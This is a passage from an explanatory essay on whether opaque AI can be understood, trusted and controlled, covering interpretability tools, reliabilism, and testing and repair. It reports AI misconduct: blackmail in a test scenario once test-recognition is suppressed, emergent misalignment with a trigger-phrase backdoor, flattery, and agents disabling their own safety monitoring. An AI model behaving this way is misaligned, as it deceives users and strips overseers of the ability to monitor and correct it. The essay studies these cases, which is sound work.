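The autoencoder had an advantage because its copies started from the altered model's weights and so carried traces of the invented documents. The test was still fair, since an auditor of a real model would build the tool the same way. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, a plain search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

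### Why good reconstruction does not make the text true

Explanations often contain false statements. Researchers can check statements about the text a model has just processed. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of statements about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about specific details. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records, for example, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on themes that recur across several tokens than on single statements. Statements about a model's unstated reasoning matter most for safety, but they are harder to verify.

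Training does not require the explanations to be true. If the verbalizer wrote "this text is about baking" whenever the text was about dogs, and the reconstructor learned to turn that sentence into the activations for dogs, reconstruction would be perfect even though every explanation was false. Because the two networks train together, the reconstruction score shows only that the reconstructor can decode what the verbalizer writes.

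Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations and by translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which makes a code based on exact wording unlikely. However, the dog code would probably survive translation, since the French sentence would still mention baking.

A later experiment came close to this imaginary case. Researchers trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and varied the starting guesses. In one version, every guess ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The round trips removed this sentence from all explanations within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping reconstruction. In another version, the researchers asked Claude to make every guess false. That autoencoder eventually explained 68% of the variance,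 compared with 70% for one trained normally, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible, meaning not true of the text. Even in the normal autoencoder, only 7.6% of statements were plausible at the end of training, down from 21% before the round trips.

The researchers suggest that a few true details may be enough for reconstruction. The explanations usually quoted the last token correctly, even in the version with false guesses, and earlier work had found that this part matters most. The false statements may also vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn, as in the dog example.

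Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, so the result may not hold for larger models. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made true statements far more often although it explained only 61% of the variance, which is another reason not to treat reconstruction as a measure of truth. An explanation needs independent support, such as the faulty training examples that confirmed the cause of the language bug.

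### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that needs less computation and returns single words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If raising one activation in a middle layer by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. The researchers calculated these tables for 1,000 prompts and averaged them to get one table for each layer.

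To read the activations h at a given layer, the lens computes

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J is the averaged table for that layer, and J h estimates how the activations would affect the final layer. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps the general tendency. The rest is the model's normal last step, in which norm rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. This gives a ranked list of words that these activations tend to make the model produce, now or later.

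Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This change is much stronger evidence than the word's appearance alone, because it shows that the model used the pattern to reach its answer.

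The lens covers only a small part of what happens inside a model. The patterns it finds, which Anthropic calls the J-space, make up under 10% of the model's internal activity, and only a few dozen concepts are present at once. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, puts the number at about 25 and points out that many of the words are redundant. According to further analyses it describes, these words amount to about six coherent ideas.

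But some tasks depend heavily on this small part. When Anthropic removed the most active J-space patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero. In another experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". The model said the language was French when asked to name it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. Evidently, the model also represents the language somewhere that the edit did not reach.

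Anthropic also used the lens on the blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". The model never resorted to blackmail when unaltered, but sometimes did when the researchers switched off the patterns associated with testing. Nanda cautioned that switching off a concept may also stop the model from writing the corresponding words, which could change what it does next. He still expected some real effect, because the original model refrained from blackmail even when it did not mention a test.

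The method cannot find concepts that need more than one token, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. It shows which concepts are present but not how the model arrived at them. Nanda's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts to build the lens. Nanda considers the method clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model but less useful for confirming them. It takes much less compute to run than a natural language autoencoder, which generates about 500 tokens for every token it explains and becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

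### Are neurons already readable?

The case for sparse autoencoders rests on the idea that individual neurons are too tangled to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues that this idea is mostly wrong. He writes that he and other researchers who helped establish it misread their own evidence.

Their most famous example was a neuron in an early image-recognition model, InceptionV1, that responded to both cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now believes the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He blames the confusing neurons in the model's later layers on design flaws and weak research tools. When he trained a version with ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy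 to interpret.

He also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, looking separately at the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation, which he calls its poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

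Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a single job that branched out, but a stricter reader might count two.

Other research supports part of Cammarata's case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's neurons describe its activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reported in November that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that researchers can predict when they activate. Goodfire tested sparsity by keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each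 layer for each token and setting the rest to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

Nanda objected that Cammarata's claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

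Researchers could name a job for 90% of a model's neurons and still understand very little of the whole. In the two-unit spam filter described earlier, a reader could sum up each unit in a sentence, yet the word "winner" raised the score of one message and lowered that of another. To explain an output, a reader must also know how the units combine. Even with only 320 active neurons in each layer, a language model with 40 layers would use 12,800 neurons for a single token. Nanda had drawn a related distinction in July, between tools that find what a model represents and tools that find how it computes it. Names for neurons mostly help researchers find what the model represents.

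Larger models also give researchers more neurons to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

The two sides may also be looking at different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects overlapping features in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. If so, Cammarata could be right about the neurons, and researchers would still need tools such as the Jacobian lens to read the stream. It is also uncertain how far Goodfire's results apply to the leading companies' models. In *Datasets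 Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a generally favorable commentary, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders do not know how those models are built, but thinks it reasonable to expect some of the work to transfer.

### What internal evidence can establish

Finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained many small classifiers to detect facts such as the length of a sentence from activations, but a model's answer might not depend on that length. Barez and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey, urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information, and treat causal verification as a separate step. The spider experiment included this step, and changing the pattern changed the answer. The result supports a conclusion about that pattern in that task,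 but provides little evidence about the rest of the model.

Showing that something is absent from a model is much harder than showing that it is present. A tool that finds no sign of deception may have missed it. The Jacobian lens would miss a plan that no single token expresses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a secret behavior trained into it. A natural language autoencoder might then fail to report that information. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one risk of this research, and incompleteness and robustness against adversaries as two of its unsolved problems.

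The survey proposes combining internal evidence with behavioral tests, because standard safety training and attempts to provoke bad behavior are not robust against a model that behaves well while pursuing other aims. It leaves open when understanding a model's internal mechanisms is necessary.

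## Is reliability enough if nobody can explain the system?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. Doctors had good reasons to use both drugs anyway, because they could see what happened to the people who took them. A randomized trial, in which researchers choose by lot who receives a treatment and compare outcomes, gives even better reasons. It can show that the treatment works without showing how.

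The philosopher Alex John London argues that hospitals should judge AI in the same way, since plausible explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could, expecting this to stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. *The Allure of Simplicity* summarizes London's position as a consistency argument that machine learning models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. If a readable model finds 85 of every 100 tumors and an opaque one finds 92, a hospital that insists on the readable model misses seven more tumors in every 100.

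London does not think a good score on old records is enough. He argues that hospitals should use a model only for the task researchers have tested it on, and that trials should compare it with ordinary care.

### Justified belief without an explanation

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists don't need to check every step of a computation before believing its result. Under such a requirement, scientists could believe very few results. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine can make a good cup by luck, but when a reliable machine makes one, the next is likely to be good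 too.

The researcher can't simply assume that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek require reasons, and they list four sources:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree.
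- The history of successes and failures with similar methods.
- Expert knowledge, which is weak on its own because one expert's judgment may be idiosyncratic.

AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, has a strong case by these standards. Beisbart notes that it has predicted more than 200 million structures and that a high fraction were highly accurate when compared with data. Beisbart thinks people are justified in believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation.

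A high score alone would not satisfy a reliabilist. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends reliabilism to machine learning and discusses a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen member of one group higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Durán reads the figure as the share of photos the network classified correctly, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photos.

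Durán argues that this still gives nobody a reason to believe that a person is a criminal because of their face, because an algorithm's reliability also depends on outside factors such as the standards of the relevant science and the judgment of a competent research community. This answer defends reliabilism against the example, but it requires people to understand a good deal about the subject. They reject the face classifier because they know something about crime and faces, even if they know nothing about the network. Durán's theory does not require an explanation of the model, but it works best where people can already explain much of the subject.

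How reliable a system must be also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that assessing reliability requires considering the people involved and the ethical stakes.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted patient characteristics.

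The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to a later first-hand account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

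A hypothetical example shows why a test on past data could not reveal the danger. Suppose 1,000 patients have asthma, and 5% of them would die with intensive care but 25% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 5% risk. The researchers test it on other patients from the same records, who received the same care, and about 5% of those with asthma died, so the prediction looks accurate. Changing it to 25% would lower the model's test score, although 25% is the risk the hospital needs to know when deciding whether to send these patients home. If the hospital relied on the 5% prediction and sent all 1,000 home, 250 would die instead of 50.

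The model and the hospital are dealing with two different probabilities:

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 25%

The records contain only the first, so more records of the same kind would not help. They would just make the model's estimate of the 5% more precise.

The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma rule too, since it had learned from the same patients and was more accurate, but they never saw the rule in the network. They knew several ways to correct this fault, such as removing asthma from the data. But they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns they did not know about, for example about pregnant women, who might also have received more aggressive care. They therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern as well, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change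 it.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a more accurate kind of readable model, using records of 14,199 patients. It calculates

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one characteristic, and each fᵢⱼ gives the contribution of a pair. The pneumonia model has 46 characteristics and 10 pairs. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14%, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least another full point, which raises it to 30% or more. Doctors can look at each curve separately and delete or redraw it.

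The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk. It gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as well, perhaps because they too received care sooner. The 1990s project had not recognized the last two problems, although some of its models were readable. People find a fault in a readable model only if they read it and the pattern surprises them. Doctors would probably have left in a false pattern that matched their expectations.

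A reliabilist can reply that the model was accurate and the hospital planned to use it for the wrong purpose. Caruana (2022) partly agrees in a later talk, calling the unrepaired model good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. Insurers want to know how many customers will die given the care they normally receive. The trials London demands would also have caught the error, but only through the deaths of asthma patients at home, whereas reading the rule exposed the error before any trial began.

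### Do readable models cost accuracy?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that people must necessarily give up accuracy to get a model they can read. The neural network's large lead in the 1990s suggests that they must. Rudin makes the claim mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure. With such data, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

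The results of Caruana and colleagues support this. The table gives the AUC of the five methods they compared on each of two tasks. The additive models are the readable ones, with a curve for every characteristic.

| Method | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
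| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The best readable model came first on one task and nearly matched the best opaque one on the other. However, the model for predicting hospital readmission had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed the six most important terms for each of three patients rather than trying to examine the whole model. A doctor could check any prediction this way, but would find it much harder to search the whole model for something like the asthma rule.

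Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict reoffending. A model with three rules, which considers only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well, and a defendant could check its rules by hand. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, and Rudin points out that clerks make typing errors when they enter them. If they get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

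Being able to interpret a model can also make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved accuracy much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and starting again.

Many developers keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, usually a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, since an imitation that always matched the original could replace it. The imitation can also reach the same prediction for a different reason. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. An imitation that uses race could match many of the predictions and lead a judge to believe that the model rated a defendant high-risk for being Black,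 although the model never used race.

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin has proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Taken literally, this rule requires proof that no such model exists, but a failed search shows only that one team did not find one. A regulator could more reasonably require a serious attempt to find one.

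The rule is most convincing for courts, lenders and hospitals that work with data in tables. Rudin argues that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. But no one has a readable set of rules that can hold a conversation or write software as well as a large language model, so for those tasks the choice is between an opaque system and a much less capable one.

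### Is there a double standard?

People are opaque too. A loan officer may turn down an applicant because of a first impression, yet sincerely give the applicant's income as the reason. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, conclude that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people can be. Judges explain their decisions in terms of beliefs and aims, and nobody asks them to describe the activity of their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think that similar explanations should usually be enough for machines.

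Their diagnosis has some support from psychology. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society on research by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues, who think people object more to opaque algorithms than to human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

This shows that people trust human explanations too much, but not that they should trust machines equally. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people but argues that what remains hidden is different. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and similar from person to person. Developers train AI systems on very different data for very different goals, and replace them quickly. Long experience with people is therefore little help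 in predicting how a new model might go wrong. Hill also claims that human opacity is safe. That is too generous, given the history of human prejudice, but people at least know many of the ways other people are prejudiced.

Machines also differ from people in how their errors are distributed. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors misjudges 5% of patients, at random and independently of the others. If a patient sees two doctors, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Now suppose all the doctors follow the same model, which misjudges the 5% of patients who have a certain condition. The average error rate is still 5%, but all the errors fall on those patients. A second opinion from another hospital repeats the mistake if that hospital uses the same model.

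The contrast between doctors and a shared model is less sharp in practice, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and share some of the same prejudices, so their errors are not independent. A shared model also has the advantage that its developer can correct a fault for all users at once, whereas retraining 1,000 doctors takes years. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and that is harder when no doctor disagrees with the model.

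The comparison with people therefore supports extra scrutiny of any system that many people use, but that scrutiny doesn't have to involve an explanation. Regular testing on small groups of patients might find the same fault. Researchers can also run a model thousands of times with one detail changed, which they can't do with a judge. This doesn't settle whether people should have a legal right to an explanation.

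Whether a system acts alone also matters. Blackman (2025) reviews the debate in medicine and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### Intellectual debt

In a 2019 New Yorker essay, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain used the term "intellectual debt" for the gap in understanding that remains when people discover that something works before they know why. Aspirin was an example until researchers discovered its mechanism. Zittrain worries that machine learning produces answers without explanations on a much larger scale. People who have no independent idea of the right answer may not be able to tell when a model is wrong.

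Each debt may be reasonable on its own, but Zittrain worries more about what happens when they combine. Suppose one opaque model estimates the demand for a drug, another sets its price from that estimate, and a third decides how much a hospital should order. If the hospital runs out, the staff must find out which of the three failed, and nobody can say what any of them was responding to. Tests of each model alone may not have covered the inputs it gets from the others.

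Debt also becomes a problem when conditions change. A reliability score measures performance on a particular set of cases, and users can't tell from the score alone which other cases it covers. Ratti describes shortcuts, in which a model reaches high accuracy through features that have little to do with its task. For example, a network might use non-medical information in medical images to classify them as cancer or non-cancer.

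Suppose a cancer center stamps a small mark on its scans, and in the test data 90% of marked scans show cancer and 90% of unmarked scans do not. A model that looks only at the mark is right 90% of the time. If a general hospital then buys the same scanner and stamps every scan, the model diagnoses cancer in every patient there. If 2% of them have the disease, its accuracy falls from 90% to 2%, though the model itself has not changed. Someone could have predicted this before the hospital used the model by knowing that it relied on the mark, but not by knowing only its test score.

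The analogy with aspirin still has some force, because drugs can also fail in new populations. But an aspirin tablet contains the same substance year after year, so experience with it accumulates. Developers often replace a model within months, and the new version may have learned different shortcuts. Vallor and Wu (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people in general already adopt reliabilism toward machine learning without saying so. If that is right, many users are taking on this debt without looking for the evidence that Durán and Formanek require.

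### A proof that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes be certain of an AI's answer without trusting the AI. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported the release and Claude's part in finding the proof. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann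 Hypothesis* (2026) that further computer checks confirmed both the result and a 76,000-line version of the proof that had appeared on November 25.

Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or basic assumptions. It accepts "a = c" given "a = b" and "b = c", but not given "a = b" alone. Claude's reliability is therefore irrelevant to whether the theorem is true. If Claude had produced 999 false proofs first, Lean would have rejected them, and the one it accepted would be just as certain. People need only trust the checking program, which is far simpler than Claude, and confirm that the statement it checked is the Riemann hypothesis.

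Certainty of this kind is different from understanding. Durán and Formanek call a justification surveyable if it is finite in length and someone can check it in a finite time, and they add that the limits depend on who is checking. At ten seconds a line, a person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 24 years to read 17 million lines. The shorter version, at 76,000 lines, would take about 26 working days, but a person who checked it all would learn only that the theorem is true, which the computer had already established. To understand why it is true, a mathematician would want to know which ideas the argument depends on, which steps are routine, and whether the same ideas solve other problems.

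Most AI outputs have no such checker. The claim "This patient can safely go home" cannot be proved from a list of basic assumptions, and evidence about it arrives only after the decision, if at all. If the hospital admits the patient, nobody learns what would have happened at home. A programmer can test software that an AI has written, but ordinary tests cover only the cases that someone thought of.

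People can sometimes catch a system's errors without being able to explain them. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine an opaque security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who looks at the video can see that the person has no weapon, without knowing why the system made the mistake. If the same system controlled an autonomous weapon, there might be nobody to check the video.

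Astronomers face a harder version of this problem because they cannot visit a black hole to check their images of it. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can still trust an opaque imaging method if other methods provide independent checks on its results, and that they then have little need to make it explainable. The checks must be truly independent. Astronomers do not fully understand their simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the center of our galaxy. A model trained on those simulations could inherit their errors, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either was right. The pneumonia researchers' tests had a similar weakness, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients and had received the same care.

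## Can people test, correct and keep up with AI they cannot explain?

People can control a machine without understanding it if they can find its faults, fix them without causing new ones, and check its work as fast as it produces it. Kissinger also asked whether people could improve AI. That is a separate question, because a more capable system may be harder to control.

### What a clean test record shows

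Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 tasks and sees no failures. The model may still fail sometimes, because rare failures may not have come up. If it fails on each task with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can work out how high p would have to be for a clean record to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

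p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n independent tests show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 tests the bound is 0.03%, so if people use the model a million times a day, the test results are compatible with up to 300 failures a day. The developer would need three million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

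The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the model might never fail. Even 300 failures a day would hardly matter if each were a clumsy sentence rather than a deleted database. But the rule shows why testing alone is a weak guarantee against rare but serious failures.

It also assumes that the tests are independent. A developer might write 100 questions and have a program rephrase each one 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the 10,000 tests amount to only 100 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. The bound also doubles, to 6/n, if the program that grades the answers misses half of all failures, because a clean record then limits only the failures the program can detect.

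The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the tests, and the model fails on a tenth of them. At a million uses a day, that is 1,000 failures a day, more than three times the bound, and running more of the same tests would never reveal them. A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Anthropic found signs of such recognition far more often in tests than in real conversations.

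Developers can partly avoid this problem by releasing a model first to a few users and then to more, since early use is a realistic test. This method works for failures that are visible and do little harm, such as wrong answers that users report. It works badly for failures that nobody notices, and it does not help if a single failure would be a disaster.

Testing also takes time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It runs a model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Staff then look for runs where the model scored well by cheating, and several people check the suspicious ones. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks.

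### Repair without a diagnosis

The simplest way to fix a model is to restore an older version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it now flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days. It later reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had done well in automated tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery. It could remove the flattery without knowing exactly which change had caused it, because it still had the old weights.

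Developers can go back to an older version only if one without the fault exists. Otherwise they usually retrain the model on examples of the behavior they want. Training changes whichever weights reduce the error, whether or not they caused the fault, and those weights may also affect other outputs.

The two-unit spam filter described earlier shows how this can happen. It gives a message containing only "winner" a score of −1, so lottery scams get through. Suppose retraining raises the weight for "winner" in unit A from 1 to 5. Unit A is now 5 and unit B is still 2, so the message scores 3 × 5 − 2 × 2 = 11 and goes to the spam folder, as intended. But a message with "free", "winner" and "meeting", perhaps an invitation to a free meeting with a competition's winner, now scores 6 instead of −6 and goes to the spam folder too. An engineer can find this side effect by checking all eight combinations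 of the three words, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all.

In the readable pneumonia model, by contrast, a doctor could redraw the curve for one characteristic and know that the other curves would stay the same.

### Emergent misalignment

Side effects in language models can be much broader than in the spam filter. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 additional examples, all about coding. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw.

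The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight of these questions it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. In some answers it said that AI should enslave people, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. A later version of the study, published in Nature (2026), reported rates as high as 50% for some models.

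Two comparisons narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. So insecure code alone was not enough to produce the effect. Apparently the deception of the user also mattered, and the training strengthened a general tendency toward harmful behavior instead of just a habit of writing bad code.

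In another variant, the replies contained flaws only when the user's message included a trigger phrase. The resulting model answered the open questions badly about half the time when they included the trigger, and less than 0.1% of the time when they did not. A tester who did not know the phrase could have run hundreds of tests without seeing anything wrong.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. They also deliberately chose harmful training data, which a careful developer would try to remove. Still, the experiment shows that the effects of training can extend far beyond the subject of the training examples, and that looking at the examples is not always enough to predict those effects.

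*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a later paper by OpenAI researchers (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), reports that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to repair this particular fault. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after the harmful training, and found a likely cause in a feature that they linked to toxic characters in text. Strengthening that feature made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it in the harmfully trained model made such answers rarer.

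Retraining repaired the model without a diagnosis, but the only evidence of the repair was a new round of tests, which have the same limits as any other tests. Developers can also use the feature to check whether the suspected cause is still active.

Developers do not always find out why a system misbehaved. In October 2026 OpenAI described cases in which its own AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission to do so. OpenAI said that this might be a harmless kind of excessive persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A company in this position can block the specific action or train against it, but it cannot tell which other instructions would have a similar effect.

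### Improvement without understanding

Kissinger's question about improvement has a clearer answer, because AI models have improved enormously while people still understood little of how they work. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every earlier model, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

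Researchers can make this progress because they can measure it. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives two successive correct tokens the probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time. A researcher can try a new training method on a small model and keep it if the loss falls, without knowing what the model has learned that makes its predictions better.

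Plant breeders worked in much the same way for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Each year they planted seed from the best plants. This produced larger grains, because farmers could see grain size, but it did not reliably improve properties they could not see.

The success of AI research suggests that people can improve an opaque system in any respect they can measure. But they may at the same time make it worse in a respect they don't measure, as OpenAI did when its update increased flattery. So growing capability does not show that control is growing with it. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and they warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Researchers still know far more than they did in 2018 about which training methods work.

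In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits for pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss for this purpose. One difficulty is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore become much more capable at that stage without coming any closer to the limit.

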